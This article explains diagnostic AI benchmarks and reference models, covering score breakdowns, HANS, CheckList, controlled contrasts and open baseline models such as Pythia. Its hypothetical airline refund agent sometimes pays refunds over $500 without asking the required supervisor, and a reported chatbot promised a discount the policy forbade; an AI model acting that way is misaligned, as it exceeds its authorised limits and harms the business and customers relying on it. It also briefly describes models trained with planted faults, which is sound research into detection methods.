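# Shared benchmarks and reference models for diagnosing AI failures

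## What a diagnostic benchmark and a reference model are

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that many groups use to compare their systems. *BetterBench*, a review of 24 benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, uses a definition in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a research community adopts them as its shared way to compare systems. Most benchmarks measure how well a system performs. A diagnostic benchmark is a shared set of tests designed to find the conditions under which a system fails and the plausible causes. A reference model is a fixed model that several groups can use, with properties documented well enough for others to test a measurement method on it.

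### From items to a score

A benchmark is a set of test items, such as multiple-choice questions, faulty programs to fix or customer complaints to answer. Testers usually run the model inside a harness, software that wraps each item in a prompt, supplies any tools, limits the time and length of the answer, provides an environment to act in and scores the result. The harness scores multiple-choice answers against an answer key. A language model (an AI system that produces text) often grades open-ended answers against a list of criteria. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators check these automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Each item yields a score, usually 1 or 0, and the average over all items is the aggregate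 score that determines a model's place on a ranking.

An error at any of these steps can make the number wrong while the model stays the same. A harness may cut off an answer before its last line, or a scorer may reject a correct answer because of its layout. The number can also mislead because of contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well on questions it could not otherwise answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property, or "construct", it is said to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The Network asks evaluators in its guidance to define the construct before they run anything and to measure its components separately.

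### Why a total score cannot diagnose

Suppose an airline tests two models as customer-service agents. It writes 200 questions, 50 on each of four subjects, and each model answers 160 correctly.

| Subject | Items | Failures, Model A | Failures, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Seat changes | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Refunds | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Bereavement fares | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total passed | 200 | 160 | 160 |

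Both models score 80%, so they tie on any ranking by overall score. Model A gets a fifth of the questions wrong in every subject, while Model B makes no mistakes on three subjects and fails four bereavement questions in five. An engineer repairing Model B would look for something peculiar to bereavement fares, such as a missing policy text, a rule with an awkward exception, or a wrong answer key (in which case the model needs no repair). For Model A, the engineer would start with whatever the four subjects have in common, perhaps a harness that truncates long answers. The airline could also use Model B immediately if it sent bereavement cases to a human colleague, but excluding one subject wouldn't fix Model A's error rate on the others.

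Even the tie depends on the mix of questions. Let *w* be the share of bereavement questions in the test. Model A scores 0.8 whatever *w* is, while Model B scores (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*w*. The two are equal only at *w* = 0.25, the share the airline happened to choose. If a tenth of the questions were about bereavement fares, Model B would lead by 92% to 80%. If half were, it would trail by 60% to 80%.

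*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the same argument about difficulty instead of subject matter. Each question adds equal weight at its own level of difficulty, so a model can improve a lot in a range where the test has no questions while its score hardly changes. The paper proposes checking the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's spread of difficulty and the spread the evaluator cares about, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. It also proposes checking the widest gap between neighbouring questions on the difficulty scale.

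Real systems have shown Model B's pattern. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the result down, they found that the program misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing only light-skinned faces would have raised the measured accuracy without any change in the program.

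A breakdown by group shows where the failures lie, but not why they happen. A diagnostician looks for a failure mode, which is a recurring way of failing, described by its conditions, the behaviour seen and, where known, its cause. Model B's forty failures could belong to one failure mode or to several. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar real case in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian court held the airline to the promise. If the chatbot's instructions included the policy, the model failed to follow a rule. If they only listed the permitted discounts, it failed to infer that others were forbidden. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but adding the policy to the instructions might fix only the second failure, since in the first the model already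 had the policy.

### The case for rankings

There is still a serious scientific argument for ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but argues that they have driven so much progress because models often rank in the same order on different datasets, even when their scores differ. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks.

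The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that was central to image recognition research in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models on the original test images and on newly collected ones. On one version of the new set, none of the top thirteen models in the old ranking moved by more than one place. Accuracy was less stable than the ranking, falling by 11% to 14% between the old and new test sets, according to *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024).

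Salaudeen and Hardt then tried a much harsher test. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with entirely different categories, using software to select web images by their captions, with no human labelling. They trained nine model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracies ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. A choice between designs made on one dataset would therefore have held up on a very different one.

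Someone studying failures would read the same results differently, because a ranking can stay the same while every model gets worse. This happens when a new condition lowers every model's score by the same number of points. A reader who saw only the order of the ImageNet models would have missed the drop in accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports an extreme case. All four models tested failed on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to decline or to point out the problem. Four models is a small sample, but no ranking of them could have revealed this weakness. The best performer overall can also fail on cases that others get right. Burnell and colleagues cite a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed cancers that all six had found.

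Salaudeen and Hardt warn against applying their result to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities. In his essay, Hardt adds that the earlier stability of rankings does not extend to today's language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones. He also points out that models train on different amounts of material resembling the test, and nobody outside a company knows how much its model saw.

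Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried to remove that inequality in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and measured how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the models as released, the average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about three pairs of models in four. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same practice material for each benchmark, and the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about seven pairs in eight. The models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

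Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a training method that needs only one labelled example and also found that equal preparation brings rankings closer together. They caution that the results of ordinary fine-tuning depend on the choice of practice material, which made a single model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark vary by more than 16%.

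In published scores, models with special training in reasoning were about 27 percentage points ahead of the base model they came from. When Wang and Heckel had every model practise on the task first, most of that lead disappeared, though one family of models kept an advantage. They conclude that the base model had failed largely because the task was unfamiliar. Removing that effect makes for a better comparison when choosing a model to adapt, but it hides the cause that someone diagnosing the base model is looking for. Practice also changes the model, so a failure that users encounter in the released version may disappear before anyone measures it.

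Changes in a ranking are also hard to interpret. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares rankings from a fixed test with rankings from newly generated items in the same field. It treats disagreement as a reason to investigate, since either the models or the test's design may be the cause. The paper's rule is to suspect the test if the disagreement is concentrated in a few categories and the models if it is spread evenly. That rule seems too hasty. Model B's trouble with bereavement fares is limited to one category and may still be real, so someone has to read the items to find the cause.

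### Comparing systems, finding causes and testing methods

A shared instrument has three uses, which differ in what stays fixed. The first is to compare systems, by keeping the test constant and changing the model. The Network's guidance requires the same graders and scoring criteria for all models, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

To find the cause of a failure, an investigator instead keeps one model and changes the conditions, preferably one at a time. In the airline's case, that means asking the same bereavement questions with and without the policy in the instructions. The difference between the two results matters more than either result alone, so such paired questions might be quite poor at distinguishing good models from better ones.

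The remaining use is to find out whether a detection method works. Suppose a team claims that its software can tell from a model's internal workings whether the model has a hidden fault. Trying the software on an ordinary commercial model reveals little about whether it works, because nobody knows whether a fault it reports is real. The team needs models already known to have or lack such a fault, much as a laboratory checks its scales with a known weight. Reference models mainly serve this purpose. They include planted-fault models, which researchers train to have a known fault. A small, old model whose training data is on file can be a more useful reference model than the most capable current one, about which outsiders know little.

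Machine translation has long combined two of these uses. According to Saxon and colleagues, the field's annual conference has run shared tasks since 2006 that test both translation systems and the metrics for judging translations.

### The call for a measurement science

*Benchmarks as Microscopes*, the essay that discusses the Air Canada case, is an early argument for making AI measurement its own discipline. Its title refers to the history of optics. Galileo built his own instruments, as did other scientists for centuries, until the work required more skill than they had and specialists took over. Saxon and colleagues compare AI evaluation to that early stage because the people who study models also build the tests. They propose a separate profession of "model metrology". Each of its benchmarks would cover a concrete task whose limits an expert can state, and would generate new items instead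 of reusing a fixed list. Users could run the benchmarks with their own models and rules. Saxon and colleagues admit that generated tests also go stale once developers learn the generator's quirks.

Their main aim was to predict how a system will perform once it is in use. Diagnosis also requires finding out why it fails, and a test could predict every wrong promise by an airline's chatbot without showing the reason. The institutions that have since taken up the subject are still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has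 since turned to the science of evaluation. Its 2026 guidance covers choosing and running existing tests, but not building new ones or interpreting the results, both of which a diagnostic benchmark requires.

The builders of a diagnostic benchmark first state the failure exactly and design tests that separate its possible causes. They then need reference models, such as fully documented open models that serve as common baselines. If they also use models with planted faults, they must check that those faults resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. Several laboratories run the same test to see whether they get the same result. Analysts work out why particular runs failed and report the failure rate for each condition, with its uncertainty. They will also find mistakes in the benchmark, which someone must repair. Genomics, protein prediction and climate science have all had to share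 instruments, and their experience helps in deciding who should hold the tests and models, who should run them and when to retire them.

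## Stating the failure and designing tests that separate its causes

A complaint such as "the chatbot is unreliable on bereavement fares" is too vague to test. An investigator first has to settle which system the complaint concerns, when it fails and what exactly it does wrong. Next come a suspected cause, the rival causes, and a result that would count against the suspicion. For the airline's Model B, the finished statement might look like this:

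| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed version of Model B, with the airline's harness and instructions |
| Conditions | The customer asks about a bereavement fare, and the instructions contain the full policy |
| Behaviour | The model promises a discount that the policy excludes |
| Suspected cause | The model overlooks exceptions near the end of a long policy |
| Rival causes | The harness cuts off the end of the policy; the model goes by other airlines' rules, which it saw in training; the answer key is wrong |
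| Result against the suspicion | The failure rate stays the same when the exception moves to the top of the policy |

It helps to write the last row before running anything, because afterwards an investigator can usually interpret the result to fit the suspicion. The list of rival explanations also shows that the proposed test is still weak. If the failures stop once the exception moves to the top, the model may have been overlooking late text, or the harness may have been cutting it off. The investigator would have to read the prompt that reached the model to tell which.

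Ordinary test items often don't help here, because a model can answer them correctly while following the wrong rule. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. Each training item has two numbers and an answer, such as 8, 12 and 10. The second number is always 4 more than the first, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every item, and more items of this kind would not show which rule a model follows. An item without that link does separate the rules. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the language model Llama 3.1 8B followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of such items and the second-number rule on 34.7%.

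### HANS and its three predicted shortcuts

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set whose items separate rules in this way. It concerns natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise "entails" the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. By 2019 several models did well on MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who built HANS, suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that the models were matching words instead of working out meanings. They described in advance three wrong rules, or shortcuts, that they expected the models to use, each a narrower version of the one before.

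| Shortcut | The model answers "entailed" whenever | A pair on which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

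They expected these shortcuts mainly because of the training data. MNLI's training set has 392,702 pairs, of which 2,158 support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn to treat "not" as a sign of an exception and apply the overlap rule to everything else. On an ordinary test with the same mix, a model that got every exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

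Half of HANS therefore consists of exceptions. For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each, or 30,000 in all. They also tried to rule out other explanations for a low score. They kept every sentence plausible so that a model couldn't base its answer on the implausibility of, for example, a book reading a student. Where an item depends on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern the item needs.

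They then tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical parse, and BERT had already been trained on a very large body of text. On pairs where a shortcut gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MNLI and on the exceptions.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap exceptions | Subsequence exceptions | Constituent exceptions |
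|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A model that found the exceptions too hard would guess and score about 50%. These models scored near zero, as expected if they were using the shortcuts, which is much more informative than a score near 50%. People showed a different pattern of errors. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), while three linguists averaged 97%.

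The scores still did not show whether the models failed because of their design or their training data. McCoy and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, which were built from HANS's templates but did not appear in HANS. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on all three kinds of exception, so their design had not caused the failures. DA reached only 26% on the overlap exceptions, as expected of a model with no access to word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the improvement was barely visible on the ordinary test.

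To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, the researchers retrained it again with some sentence types left out. It handled a few of the missing types well, but its score on passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow fell from 100% to 0%, probably because every passive in the added data had a hypothesis that doesn't follow. They also tested the retrained model on another team's sentences, which involve comparisons. Its score rose from 28% to 73% on short exceptions, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. So the training data was at fault, but retraining fixed less of the problem than a score of 100% suggests.

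### Later models on HANS

BERT trained in the ordinary way still fails. *UNMASK* (2026) reports averages of about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of exception.

Larger language models do better, but unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested several of them on samples of HANS, with no worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got all the overlap exceptions right, but only 73.5% of the subsequence exceptions and 80% of the constituent ones. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model, scored 6% and 0.8% on those two, close to BERT's earlier results. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61.3%.

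The effect of putting worked examples in the prompt seems to depend on which examples are used. In most cases they made Yuan and colleagues' models worse. But *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that six models without instruction training scored poorly with no examples and improved greatly with just one. Yuan and colleagues took their examples from MNLI, where the shortcuts nearly always work, which may explain part of the difference, though the two groups also tested different kinds of model. Madaan and colleagues also checked for contamination in two models they had trained themselves, and found little or no HANS text in the training data.

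In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87% but the MNLI score fell to 75%. The HANS gain is not evidence of better understanding. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o answered "not entailed" more often, which is the correct answer for half of HANS. There is little evidence on newer systems. Madaan and colleagues observed that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had published a score on this kind of task at release.

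### CheckList's three kinds of test

Building HANS required a team of linguists and a precise theory about one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method meant for a product team to use in an afternoon. CheckList is a grid with capabilities, such as negation or handling names, down the side and three types of test across the top. The paper applies it to commercial programs that rate the sentiment of text, using tweets about airlines. The failure rates below are for Google's program in late 2019.

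A minimum functionality test uses simple items with obvious answers. Ribeiro and colleagues filled in a template with lists of words to produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of them negative. The program failed 76.4% of them.

An invariance test changes a part of the input that should not affect the output. In one such test, researchers swapped place names in tweets, for example changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about wanting to fly there. The program's rating changed in 20.8% of cases.

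A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. In one such test, adding phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets made the program's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same program, so they need no answer key and a team can run them on unlabelled customer messages. In a trial, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team that had already tested its commercial program extensively also found new faults in it.

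CheckList shows where a model is weak, but the cause may not be the capability the test is listed under. BERT failed 94.6% of tests on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". This could reflect a gap in vocabulary, but it could also come from the training labels. This BERT was trained on film reviews labeled only as positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted its prediction as neutral if its positivity score fell in the middle third. A model that never saw a neutral label might fail here regardless of what it knows about the word "Australian".

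A program that rated every tweet as neutral would fail only the minimum functionality tests. Because its rating never changes, it would pass every invariance test, and the rating would never move the wrong way in a directional test.

### Changing one feature at a time

A controlled contrast is a set of items that differ in only one feature. Gao and colleagues built one from synthetic medical cases. They fine-tuned a model on cases where an early suggested diagnosis was usually right, then tested it on new cases with and without a misleading suggestion. Accuracy was 65.8% without the suggestion and 37% with it. The clinical evidence and answer options were the same both times, so the suggestion must have caused the drop.

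It could still have done so in more than one way. The model may have relied on the suggestion, or any extra sentence might have distracted it. Testing a version whose added sentence is the same length but suggests no diagnosis would help show which. The same problem affects a test by Yuan and colleagues, who appended phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis to see whether negative words mislead models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, but the cause could be the "not" or the strangeness of ending a sentence with such a phrase. Adding "and green is green" to the same items would separate the two.

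A good contrast also includes a condition where the failure should not occur. In HANS, this condition is the set of pairs on which the shortcuts give the right answer. The models scored above 90% on these pairs, so McCoy and colleagues could rule out that the models had misread the sentences or misunderstood the task. The same pairs can also reveal the opposite bias. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Mistral 7B got 96.2% of the overlap exceptions right but only 53.9% of the ordinary overlap pairs. It was leaning towards "not entailed", so its high score on the exceptions is weak evidence that it can handle them.

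Some benchmarks come with a generator that has a separate setting for each feature. *CogniLoad* (2025) consists of logic puzzles with adjustable length, difficulty and share of distracting statements. GPT-5 solved 100% of the puzzles at the shortest setting and 76% at the longest, while the smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 75% to 25%. Varying only the length shows how much it matters on average. A tester has to vary a second feature as well to find out whether length matters more under some conditions than others.

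### A two-by-two design

Suppose the airline has an agent that pays refunds and is instructed to ask a supervisor before paying more than $500. Sometimes it pays larger refunds without asking. One engineer suspects that it stops following instructions given early on, and another suspects that it makes more mistakes of all kinds in long conversations. They can test both ideas by placing the instruction at the start or the end of the context (all the text the model receives), in both short and long conversations. The figures below are invented failure rates for two agents, C and D, with 200 runs in each cell.

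| Instruction placed at | C, short context | C, long context | D, short context | D, long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 40% | 14% | 34% |
| End | 8% | 16% | 2% | 22% |

Agents C and D have identical averages. Both fail 8% of the time in short contexts and 28% in long ones. Both fail 24% of the time when the instruction is at the start and 12% when it is at the end. Anyone who reported only the separate effects of length and position would conclude that C and D have the same problem.

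The cells show that they don't. For C, a longer context adds 32 points to the failure rate when the instruction is at the start (40 − 8) and only 8 points when it is at the end (16 − 8). The difference between those two effects, 24 points, is the interaction. For D, a longer context adds 20 points in both rows, so the interaction is zero. C fits the first engineer's suspicion, and repeating the instruction near the end would remove most of its failures in long conversations. D has two separate weaknesses, so moving the instruction would help it too, but D would still fail 22% of the time in long contexts.

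Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a simple difference with the same precision, because an interaction combines the random error of four cells. With 200 independent runs per cell, the 95% margin on C's 24 points is about 10 points either way. With 50 runs it would be about 20, and the engineers could hardly tell a large interaction from a small one. They should also decide in advance whether to measure interactions in percentage points or as ratios. D shows no interaction in percentage points, but a longer context multiplies its failure rate by eleven in one row (2% to 22%) and by less than two and a half in the other.

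The design needs three further checks. The text that makes a context long must not contain competing instructions, or the engineers would mistake the effect of conflict for the effect of length. Some refunds should be under $500, to catch an agent that asks about everything. Some runs should also omit the instruction. If agent C pays without asking in 40% of long conversations even when nobody has told it to ask, then an instruction at the start of a long context has no effect.

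### Why one change may leave several explanations standing

The program that rates every tweet as neutral is one case of a general problem that *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically. The paper's example is a model that watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed. To do this properly, the model needs the distance the droplet moves in the picture, the scale on the ruler, and the frame rate stated in the prompt.

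Suppose a tester relabels the ruler so that every mark stands for twice the length. A model that reads the ruler should report twice the speed. If the answer stays the same, the model may be following the droplet and ignoring the ruler, or it may be ignoring the video altogether and giving a plausible number. The tester can separate these causes by enlarging the whole picture, droplet and ruler together. A model that ignores only the ruler would then report a higher speed, while one that ignores the video would give the same number as before. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten wouldn't separate them, because neither model would respond to the change.

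| What the model does | Ruler labels doubled | Picture enlarged twofold | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Ignores the ruler | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Ignores how far the droplet moves | ×2 | ×½ | ×2 |
| Always reports the same speed | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |

A model that ignores the droplet's movement halves its answer when the picture is enlarged, because the same distance on the screen then represents half the length. No two columns are enough to separate all five rows. The ruler and frame-rate columns, for instance, don't distinguish the model that ignores movement from a perfect one. Enlarging the picture is especially misleading as the only test, because a perfect model and one that ignores everything both leave the answer unchanged.

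Khanbayov and colleagues prove the general version for models whose answer behaves like a product of powers. In the speed example, such a model reports a speed of *k* · *m*^*a* · *c*^*b* · *f*^*d*, where *m* is the distance in the picture, *c* the scale, *f* the frame rate and *k* a constant. An exponent of 0 means the model ignores that input, and a perfect model has *a* = *b* = *d* = 1. Taking logarithms turns each change the tester makes into one linear equation in the three unknown exponents. Doubling the ruler labels, for instance, gives log(response) = *b* · log 2. Solving for three unknowns requires three independent equations, so a test of *n* inputs needs at least *n* different changes. A bigger version of an earlier change only repeats an equation the tester already has.

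Real models need not fit that formula. Khanbayov and colleagues made all three changes for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Halving and doubling the ruler labels implied exponents for the scale of about 0.33 and −0.31, not necessarily in that order, so no single exponent described the model's behavior. Also, most features of a language test are not positive numbers that can be doubled. The table of predictions is easier to apply elsewhere than the theorem. For any proposed set of tests, a designer can write down what each rival cause predicts, and if two causes predict the same results, the set needs another kind of test.

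### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is the score a system can get without using the input in question. Khanbayov and colleagues also asked their models what length each mark on the ruler stood for. The ruler appeared equally often in true, halved and doubled versions, so a model that ignored it and always gave the true value would be right a third of the time. In general, a blind model can score no higher than the share of the most common condition, provided that the accepted ranges of answers don't overlap and nothing else in the input reveals the condition. A designer can calculate this limit before running any model.

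All three models scored far below a third. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B got none of 243 right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 1 of 240. Each kept giving round values, 0.5 or 1 millimetre per mark, when the true value was 1.5875. When the researchers told the models to ignore the video and report fixed numbers, including the true scale, all three did so every time and scored exactly a third. A ranking based only on scores would therefore put the models told to ignore the video above the same models told to use it.

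The evidence comes from 27 clips of a single laboratory set-up, and at least one model misread the ruler even in a still picture. When Khanbayov and colleagues supplied the scale as text instead, none of the models responded as a model using the scale should. Trouble reading a ruler therefore can't fully explain the failure, although the unfamiliar format may have contributed.

Another way to get a baseline is to remove part of the input and measure how much of the score remains. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) does this for sentence pairs like those in MNLI by deleting all the nouns. GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over guessing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a collection of items written to defeat existing models, the three kept only 23% to 26%, so more of the score there depends on the missing words. These measurements need to be corrected for changes in how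 often a model gives each answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 65% of the items, up from 38%. Before correction for this, it appeared to keep only 22% of its advantage.

A model that always answers "entailed" gets half the pairs in HANS right, so the benchmark's blind baseline is 50%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ChatGLM3-6B answered this way when the prompt included worked examples, scoring 100% on every set of pairs where the hypothesis follows and 0% on every set where it doesn't. The overall score of 50% alone would have looked the same as random guessing.

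### Whether tests of the same concept agree

The designs so far test a suspicion about a model. Benchmarks need testing too, since a set of items called "bias" may measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) examined 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. It adapted two old ideas from the social sciences: measures of the same concept should agree with each other, and they should agree less with measures of different concepts.

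They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, four about capability, such as reasoning, and seven about safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks because their scores were bunched too closely at the top or depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau, between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models.

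Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so it is doubtful that the two kinds measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks often agreed poorly, with correlations near zero or negative among tests of refusal, among tests of bias, and among tests of detecting unsafe content. A developer could therefore choose a model for its low bias on one test and find that it ranks near the bottom on another bias test.

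A shared format sometimes predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues divided formats into multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer added anything. In the bias tests, results for gender and race within one benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender in two different benchmarks.

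BBQ is widely used as a bias test, but a model's score may also depend on how well it reasons. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, and that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent announcements of commercial models. If a new model scores higher on BBQ, its developer may have reduced bias or only improved its reasoning.

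Correlations can't establish what a benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on nearly every capability test and make different abilities look alike. Weak agreement among safety tests may mean that "bias" covers several separate things. Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn tests, so their study provides little evidence about agents.

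Still, the study gives a designer a reason to vary format too. If the airline asks about refunds in multiple-choice form and about bereavement fares in free text, a difference in results between the two subjects may come from the format. Asking about both subjects in both forms gives another two-by-two table. To check a new test against other benchmarks, a designer can run it on some of the 53 models and compare the results with the scores Desai and colleagues released.

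### Realism and control

By design, a controlled test gives rare cases more weight than they have in use. BERT got between 84% and 96% of HANS's exceptions wrong, but such exceptions make up only about one pair in 1,500 in MNLI's training set. HANS results are therefore of very little use for estimating how often BERT would go wrong on ordinary text, because that also depends on how common the exceptions are in use, which can be measured only with natural data.

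Natural data is poorly suited to finding causes, though. At one exception in 1,500 pairs, finding 100 exceptions would require reading about 150,000 pairs. Features also tend to occur together. Customers asking about bereavement fares may write longer messages, be more distressed, and write after the flight instead of before it. If Model B fails them, any of these could be the reason.

Results on artificial items may not hold for more realistic ones. To test whether the position of irrelevant text matters, Yuan and colleagues inserted phrases like "and red is red" five times into a sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4%, but customers don't write like that, and a model might handle ordinary digressions well. A remedy that works on a simple test may also help much less on a richer one. Gao and colleagues' training method raised the share of answers that followed the intended rule from 65.3%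 to 96.3% in the task with two numbers. On the medical cases with a misleading suggestion, it raised accuracy only from 37% to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% the same model reached without the suggestion.

The better compromise is probably to start with real material and alter one thing, as Khanbayov and colleagues did with their droplet videos. The airline could take conversations in which Model B made a wrong promise, form a hypothesis from the transcripts, and produce versions of each conversation with the exception at the top of the policy and at the bottom. If position matters, the airline should then check whether Model B also fails more often in unedited conversations where the relevant exception comes late. If it doesn't, the controlled test has found a real weakness that doesn't explain the customers' complaints.

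## Using fully documented open models as common baselines

One possible cause of Model B's wrong promises was that it followed other airlines' rules from its training data. The airline cannot check this, because only the developer knows what that data contained. Outsiders don't even know for certain when a commercial model's training data ends. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a personal blog post, estimates this date by asking models about dated events and looking for the point where their errors rise, but warns that some of its guesses may be completely wrong.

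An open baseline model is a reference model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use this material to investigate where a behaviour came from. Many models described as open come with only the final weights. Anyone can run these models and study their internal workings, but can't trace a behaviour back through the training records.

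| What the developer publishes | Question it makes answerable |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Does the failure recur when another group runs the same model, and what happens inside the model when it does? |
| Training data | Did the model see the test item, or other airlines' fare rules? |
| Order of the data | Had the model already read a given text when the failure first appeared? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At what point in training did the failure appear? |
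| Training code and settings | Does the failure disappear if someone repeats the training with one change? |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units a model reads | Does the model get a word or number wrong because of how the tokenizer splits it? |
| Licence | May other groups alter the model and share the altered copy? |
| Version identifier | Did two groups test the same model? |

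### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes an early suite of language models built for this kind of research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens and used the same data in the same order for all sizes. They saved 154 checkpoints per model and released a script that recovers the exact text used at each training step. The Apache 2.0 licence allows others to modify and redistribute the models.

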